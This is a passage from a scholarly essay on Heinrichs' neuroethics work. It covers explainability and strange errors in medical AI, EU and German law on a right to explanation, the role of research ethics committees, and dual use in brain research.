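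If this is right, the physician is not as helpless as the 2019 argument implies. She can answer for her decision to rely on the model, even if she cannot say why it gave this output. Heinrichs and Eickhoff partly allow for this, since they accept that physicians can, to some extent, handle a reliable model's results responsibly. In the Parkinson's case, however, she can only vouch for the model's general record, and the patient is asking about a result that no other evidence supports. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for outputs they could not verify, which could easily happen to a junior doctor whose hospital has bought the system.

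### Whether explanations cost accuracy, and whether they are true

Heinrichs and Eickhoff assume that more accurate models are generally harder to interpret. Linear models are the easiest to interpret and deep networks the hardest, with nearest-neighbour methods and combinations of many simpler models in between. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has called this trade-off a myth. The Next Web (2020), reporting on her work, explains that the trade-off depends on the problem and the available data. INSEAD Knowledge describes simple trading rules that worked well on noisy financial data, but suggests that black boxes may sometimes be the only feasible option for image-based diagnosis.

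Brain scans are images, but the samples are usually small and noisy. Heinrichs and Eickhoff say that their ranking holds only when training samples are large enough, and that this may explain why simple models have done so well in neuroimaging. Researchers in their field may therefore often lose little accuracy by insisting on a readable model. They would lose more as data sets grow, as Heinrichs and Eickhoff hope they will.

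Readable models can still mislead. Del Giudice's *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* warns against using predictive models as explanations, because developers often deliberately make them biased and unrealistic to keep them from overfitting, or learning the accidents of the training data. A weighted sum may also give a large weight to a brain region that the disease leaves untouched, because subtracting that region's signal removes noise from other regions. A doctor who understands the model's arithmetic can therefore still misread the weight as a sign of damage. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports a mathematical result from three researchers in Germany that the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision about someone was wrong.

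In 2019, Heinrichs and Eickhoff thought that AI systems would probably be unable to give reasons in plain language for quite some time. A doctor, for example, might tell a patient that their heart is slightly enlarged for their age and they have a history of asthma, but that this combination is common and mostly harmless, so they should come back in six months. Language models now write such explanations on request, but these may not give the considerations that produced the diagnosis. A system could classify a scan by one pattern and then compose a plausible rationale from medical textbooks. To check this, developers can alter the scan, leave the history unchanged, and see whether the diagnosis and the stated reasons change together.

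Muhammad ran a different test of a language model against Brandom's account, introducing an empirical finding that clashed with one of the model's premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revision, but it did "not cleanly own withdrawals". Muhammad concludes that such explanations are tools in human reasoning and not yet clear contributions by the system itself. This small test cannot settle what newer models can do, but the result fits the 2019 argument, which was about who stands behind a claim rather than how fluently someone defends it. The doctor can still use the paragraph if she checks each point against the patient's file, because she then has reasons of her own. If she doesn't check, she may be worse off than with a bare score, since she will believe she knows the evidence behind the score.

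### Errors no human would make

With Charles Rathkopf, a co-author of the mind-reading paper, Heinrichs turned to mistakes that nobody can foresee. In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2024) first reject "trustworthy AI" as a guiding concept. The phrase owes much of its influence to 2019 guidelines by a European Union expert group, which Heinrichs and Eickhoff had cited as a sign that people were beginning to take explainability seriously. Trust can mean presuming someone's goodwill, which does not apply to software. It can also mean relying on something without checking it, but those who deploy or regulate AI should not rely on it that way. The public may well trust the institutions that oversee AI, but that is different from trusting the technology.

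Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that being trustworthy takes more than being reliable. They imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and an AI that gets 990 right. When the two disagree, they argue, it does not follow that the AI's verdict is better justified, because these figures don't show what the errors are like. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, a man called Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. Such errors would make one doubt whether his correct answers were well justified. People rarely have to spell out what human errors are like, since they make the same kinds themselves, but they cannot assume that a model's errors are similar.

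The example shows that accuracy isn't the only thing that matters, but it doesn't show that one should prefer the oncologist. She makes 50 errors to the AI's 10, so relying on her does less harm overall only if the AI's errors are on average more than five times as harmful. Rathkopf and Heinrichs recognise the problem when they discuss a limit on how strange a model's errors may be. Such a limit could force hospitals to replace accurate models with less accurate ones, and no amount of testing could prove that a model will always stay within it.

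They define a strange error as one that results from a feature of the input that people either do not notice or consider irrelevant, and that would strike people as radically wrong if they knew the truth. For example, a system that chooses among hundreds of neurological diagnoses might classify a brain tumour as meningitis. They doubt that a yes-or-no diagnosis can be wrong in so radical a way, so a model that only separates Parkinson's patients from healthy people may largely avoid the problem. The score sheet with many disorders that Heinrichs recommended in 2019 would be more prone to it.

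On most philosophical accounts, people are culpable for harm only if they were aware of the probable consequences of their actions. Engineers cannot know which strange errors their model will make, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that no investigation open to the engineers would have revealed them, so the ignorance is not their fault. The engineers remain culpable for ordinary errors that a careful analysis would have found. Once they know that strange errors occur, they must also allow for them, and anyone who conceals the problem is culpable if patients are harmed. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that informed consent may one day have to cover strange errors.

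The paper says early on that there can be harm for which no one can be blamed, but later that gaps in which no one has any culpability are unlikely. These claims are not entirely consistent, though perhaps the best way to reconcile them is that people can be culpable for taking a risk but not for the particular mistake that results. Several companies and institutions usually build and adapt a medical model, which makes it even harder to assign blame. The paper therefore proposes compensation schemes that do not depend on finding a culprit, while efforts to find one continue.

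They hope that a general theory of such errors will eventually make them predictable. *The strangest error*, a blog reply from HLRS, questions whether such a theory is possible, because a new error will develop whenever someone eliminates the last. If no such theory is possible, compensation without blame would have to be permanent. Explanations would still help in individual cases, since a doctor who sees that the meningitis diagnosis rests on an irrelevant part of the image can overrule it.

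### What European law now requires

When *Your evidence?* appeared, legal scholars disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained a right to an explanation. A recital mentions one, but some scholars thought that reading it as a right went too far. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, has since settled the main point in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the court held that she was entitled to learn which of her data the assessment had used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, and it may be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to an authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

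Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this approach to the credit bureau SCHUFA in October 2026. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the bureau must explain how it weighs each type of data. This is close to what Heinrichs and Eickhoff call interpreting a model, while an account of how different data would have changed the outcome helps to interpret a single result. Such an account is more useful to a borrower, who can pay off a loan, than to a patient, who cannot change the thickness of his cortex. It might still help the patient's doctor decide what to examine next.

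The data protection rules are aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Mondaq, the EU court held in an earlier SCHUFA case in 2023 that a credit score counts as such a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a clinic that follows a model almost automatically might owe its patients an explanation under these rules. A doctor who treats the output as one laboratory value among several probably would not owe one, although her patient can still question her before he consents to treatment.

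The EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision. It covers listed uses such as credit and recruitment. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, so this right usually does not extend to it. Manufacturers must instead make such software transparent enough for users to interpret its output, which is roughly what Heinrichs and Eickhoff wanted regulators to require before approval. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those in regulated products. These products include medical devices, according to FinTech Global's *Brussels delays high-risk AI rules, not the rulebook itself*.

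## Ethics committees, research institutions and dual use

Most of these European rules apply to finished products. While researchers are still building a model, an ethics committee is the outside body most likely to examine their project. In a 2019 chapter whose title translates roughly as "What they actually (should) do", Heinrichs proposes renaming these committees *Patientenschutzkommissionen*, or patient protection committees. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he wants to counter common misunderstandings that come with the term "ethics committee".

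### Patient protection as the main task

Researchers might misunderstand an ethics committee's role and expect it to judge their morals, and the public might mistake its approval for proof that a project is good. Both might wrongly assume that the members know better than other people what is right.

For *Philosophers in research ethics committees*, Gauckler (2021) interviewed eight current or former philosopher members of German committees. They agreed that they could not tell the other members what was right. They also said that their own ethical theories hardly mattered in committee work, that the principles came from outside sources such as the Declaration of Helsinki, and that debates on fundamental questions were rare. One of their particular jobs is to read the information sheets for patients, because as medical laypeople they notice when a sheet is hard to understand or suggestively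 worded. Eight people cannot represent every committee, but the job they describe is close to the one Heinrichs has in mind.

Others had similar ideas before Heinrichs. In 1976 a dean at the University of Ulm proposed a "Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects in Scientific Studies", according to *50 years of the first ethics commission in Germany*. Buchner, Hase and colleagues, in *Aufgaben, Regularien und Arbeitsweise von Ethikkommissionen*, report that a 2003 draft amendment to Germany's drug law described the committees as patient protection institutions. The Ulm wording was arguably better than Heinrichs', since many volunteers in brain research are healthy people, not patients. The name "patient protection committee" would also be odd for a committee with no patients among its members, and Gauckler notes that very few committee statutes call for a layperson or a patient representative.

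German constitutional law provides another argument for giving ethics committees a narrow task. Buchner and colleagues explain that the Basic Law protects the freedom of research so strongly that the state must justify any duty to submit a project for review. It can do this by citing other things the constitution protects, such as participants' lives, health and self-determination. A committee that rejected a study merely because it found the research question irrelevant would be judging the science itself, which the constitution leaves to scientists.

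In drug trials, however, committees have less power over risk than over consent and recruitment, the other two things Heinrichs wants them to check. When he wrote, Germany was adapting its law to a new EU regulation. Under the new rules, the federal drug authority has to follow the committee's decisions on consent and recruitment. On risks and benefits, the authority must give the committee's opinion considerable weight but may depart from it if it explains why in writing. Buchner and colleagues conclude that this weakens the committees. If Heinrichs is right about the committees' main task, they have lost the final say on risks and benefits, which matter most to a participant's health.

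### Ethical judgement or a legal check

Bobbert and Scherzinger (2019), who edited the volume in which his chapter appeared, differ from him in emphasis. In *Ethikkommissionen im rechtlichen und ethischen Diskurs*, they treat ethical reflection as the committees' core task. They too want the review to protect participants' dignity, rights and welfare. But they think good review requires more than efficiency, transparency and consistent verdicts, and that its ethical quality still needs to be defined. In a footnote, they worry that giving up the category of the ethical might end the search for answers to difficult questions too early.

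Bobbert (2013) writes in *Probanden- und Patientenschutz in der Forschung durch Ethikkommissionen* that ethics committees worked as a "legal review commission" in drug and device trials, which need their approval. In other studies they only advised colleagues, although she considered many of those studies ethically problematic too. Zimmermann-Acklin (2010) reports in *Darf der Staat das ethisch Richtige anordnen* that a 2006 draft of Switzerland's law on human research would have limited committees to checking legal requirements.

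Heinrichs' proposal need not lead to that. No statute can settle in advance how much discomfort a child may suffer in a study that will help only other children, so a committee that protects participants still has to make ethical judgements. His theory of consent gives it more to judge, since members can't approve a form by ticking off a fixed list of disclosures. They have to ask what the study means for these participants and whether the participants have reason to trust the team.

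The name could still affect how members see their work. Members of a large Dutch committee distinguished five roles in interviews for *A Qualitative Study on Experiences and Perspectives of Members* (Janssens, van der Borg and colleagues, 2019), and protecting participants was only one of them. They also wanted to help researchers so that medicine could progress. A body whose name mentions only protection might give less weight to patients waiting for a treatment, a concern Heinrichs raised in 2005. It is also uncertain how well committees protect anyone. In *Evaluation of research ethics committees*, Scherzinger and Bobbert (2017) call it "far from clear" to what degree they fulfil their task.

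### Which projects count as research

An ethics committee can protect participants only in projects submitted to it, and this depends partly on what counts as research. *Delimiting the concept of research*, a 2007 article Heinrichs co-wrote, says a definition is needed because people want both to promote research, since it benefits humankind, and to regulate it ethically. Under the article's definition, an activity must pass two tests to count as research, a procedural one about how people carry it out and a functional one about what it is for.

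The article is much older than Heinrichs' work on machine learning, so its application to brain models is an inference. Suppose three teams train similar models on stored brain scans:

- A university group wants to know whether brain structure is related to conscientiousness at all. It trains a model on some of the scans, tests it on the rest and publishes the result. This is research on both tests.
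- A hospital retrains a model it has bought so that it works with the hospital's own scanner. The procedure is almost the same, but the purpose is to treat the hospital's patients better, so the project probably fails the functional test.
- A company trains a personality model to sell to employers. It may follow the same steps as the university group, but it wants a product, and it may never let other scientists check its results.

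The company's model is the most likely of the three to harm people, yet under this definition training it probably isn't research and wouldn't need review by a research ethics committee. The functional test also gives teams a reason to describe their purpose in whichever way avoids review. A university group working with a company could truthfully describe the same project as science in a grant application and as product development in a contract.

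Even the university project may get only a light review. Gauckler writes that German medical researchers have to consult a committee for all research on human participants, material and data, which would include stored scans. But Buchner and colleagues found few detailed rules for university studies outside drug and device law. The higher education laws of only three of the sixteen German states contained special provisions on the committees, and in the other states the universities' own statutes governed them.

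The people who build a personality model may also be psychologists or computer scientists, who have different ethics committees or none. The spokespeople of neks (2024), a network of ethics committees in the social sciences, agree that the need for advice outside medicine is growing, but they reject the idea that medical ethicists should set the standards for other disciplines. The name "patient protection committee" would not make such standards easier to accept.

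### People outside the study

Suppose the university group does submit its personality project, and the committee rightly finds no problem with consent, risk or recruitment. If an employer later uses a model derived from the project's to reject a job applicant, the committee was not required to consider that harm to her.

Under American federal rules, review boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained in a study among its risks. There are good reasons for this. Committees cannot predict what a company will do with a published result in five years, and if they could stop a study because someone might misuse it, they could stop much useful research. But the review may be the only time outsiders examine the project before the model exists, and once a team has published a model, anyone can copy it.

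It therefore seems better to keep the committee's task narrow and leave the wider question of misuse to other institutions. The repository that stores the scans could take it on, because it already decides who gets access and can forbid users to build hiring tools. Funders could also ask about misuse before they fund a project.

The EU's AI Act does little at this stage. It exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, as well as research and development before a system comes on the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. A group that trains a personality model on stored scans and publishes a paper about it will therefore normally fall outside the Act. Data protection law still applies, but other oversight depends mostly on the group's own institution, and the Act does not require an ethics committee. If a company later builds the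 model into recruitment software, that software will have to meet the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems.

### What research organisations owe

Heinrichs co-wrote the Bonn PRINTEGER Statement (2018) with at least twenty others. Codes of research integrity are usually written for individual scientists, and the statement complements them with guidance for the organisations that employ scientists. It starts from the everyday problems of most researchers, and its advice covers training and mentoring, open discussion, sensible incentives and safe channels for whistle-blowers. Because it is a consensus document, it does not show which parts matter most to Heinrichs.

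A doctoral student's model might be 85 percent accurate on scans from her own institute and 65 percent accurate on scans from another hospital. Under any code of conduct, she should report both figures. But if her supervisor needs an impressive paper for the next grant and her contract ends soon, whether she does so depends partly on how the institute treats people who report disappointing results. Her decision also affects doctors who later rely on the model, since they may have only the published accuracy to judge it by.

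Institutions have to look after more than research integrity, because an honestly reported model can still harm people when others use it. Heinrichs also heads the Research Hub Neuroethics, a German network that began in 2024 with about one million euros over four years from the federal research ministry. According to the University of Mannheim (2024), the partners are Jülich, the Charité hospital in Berlin, the University of Mannheim and the FernUniversität in Hagen. They organise conferences and workshops, support young researchers and offer a contact point for people outside universities.

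Philipp Kellmeyer, who is responsible for involving the public, says that German neuroethics previously depended on individuals and their research groups. He also warns that devices sold directly to consumers and not covered by medical device regulation may not do what buyers expect and could send brain data to the manufacturer. The hub can draw attention to such a device but cannot take it off the market.

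In 2026 Heinrichs and ten co-authors, including Kellmeyer and Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs, published a review of neuroethics that continues one from 2018. In the abstract, which the University of Bonn reproduces, they describe growing attention to which social groups are over- or underrepresented in research and ethical debate, and to the resulting blind spots. They call for a global perspective that takes cultural differences into account and conclude that neuroethics should focus more on inclusive and participatory research.

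Inclusion matters for the accuracy of brain models, because a model trained mainly on European students may work poorly for elderly patients in India. Participation could help the job applicant. If researchers invited people like her to discuss the project before choosing what to predict, she could object to personality scores or ask the team to forbid their use in hiring. A committee that protects only research participants has no duty to listen to her. But the few people who accept such an invitation may not be typical, and researchers can ignore what they hear unless a funder or institute makes them respond.

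### Dual use

Heinrichs' own position on dual use is undocumented. His Jülich group coordinates DUMFE, a project on dual use, and he was one of three organisers of Forschungszentrum Jülich's *Workshop on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Research Contexts* (2024), which listed "dual use potential" among its topics. But he did not speak in any of the five scheduled sessions, and none had dual use in its title. DUMFE has produced a guideline for institutions. According to its foreword on PhilPeople, the guideline is the work of ethicists and philosophers of technology, with help from lawyers and members of Jülich's research ethics commission. The foreword does not mention Heinrichs, so the guideline cannot be taken as his view.

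Heinrichs comes closest to addressing dual use in a talk about AI in clinics. In his slides, *KI im klinischen Alltag* (Heinrichs, 2025), he treats AI as a tool. Users are responsible for how they use it, while manufacturers must clearly describe its functions and limits and may be responsible for malfunctions. If this applied to misuse as well, an employer who screens applicants with a personality model would be responsible for doing so. It would still be unclear whether the researchers who published the model share that responsibility, which is the main question about dual use.

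The best-known cases of dual use come from biology, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous to understand them better. In *Dual use concerns in artificial intelligence and the neurosciences*, Krauel and Frewer (2024) point out that researchers have thoroughly studied dual use in the life sciences, and they turn to AI, neurotechnology and neuroenhancement, especially their possible military uses.

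In Germany, the task falls largely to scientists. The German Research Foundation and the national academy Leopoldina run a joint committee that promotes self-regulation and awareness of dual use, and many institutions have local committees for the ethics of security-relevant research. These can consider harm to outsiders, which a committee set up to protect patients would not. But the joint committee reserves the label "of concern" for research whose results others could directly misuse to do significant harm. Instructions for making a virus more infectious clearly fit that description, but a personality model fits it less well because it harms applicants one at a time and only after an employer decides to use it.

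The joint committee discussed brain research at a Berlin conference in October 2025. The programme, Leopoldina's *Neurotechnologie zwischen Vision und Verantwortung* (2025), included the questions of whether researchers can influence how others use their methods for surveillance or manipulation, and whether they should leave some topics unstudied. Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs led a discussion there on the misuse of brain-computer interfaces.

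The Human Brain Project, a large EU research programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, made ethics part of the project. It spent about five percent of its budget on the social sciences and humanities, according to its own overview (Human Brain Project, 2023). Its 2018 opinion on "responsible dual use" covered political, security, intelligence and military uses, which is broader than the usual distinction between civilian and military research. The project wanted to follow each opinion with an action plan, but the overview lists one only for data protection. In its last phase, the project moved ethicists into the scientific work packages. Ethicists who work alongside the scientists can raise a possible misuse while a model is still easy to change, but they are less independent than an outside committee because the project pays them.
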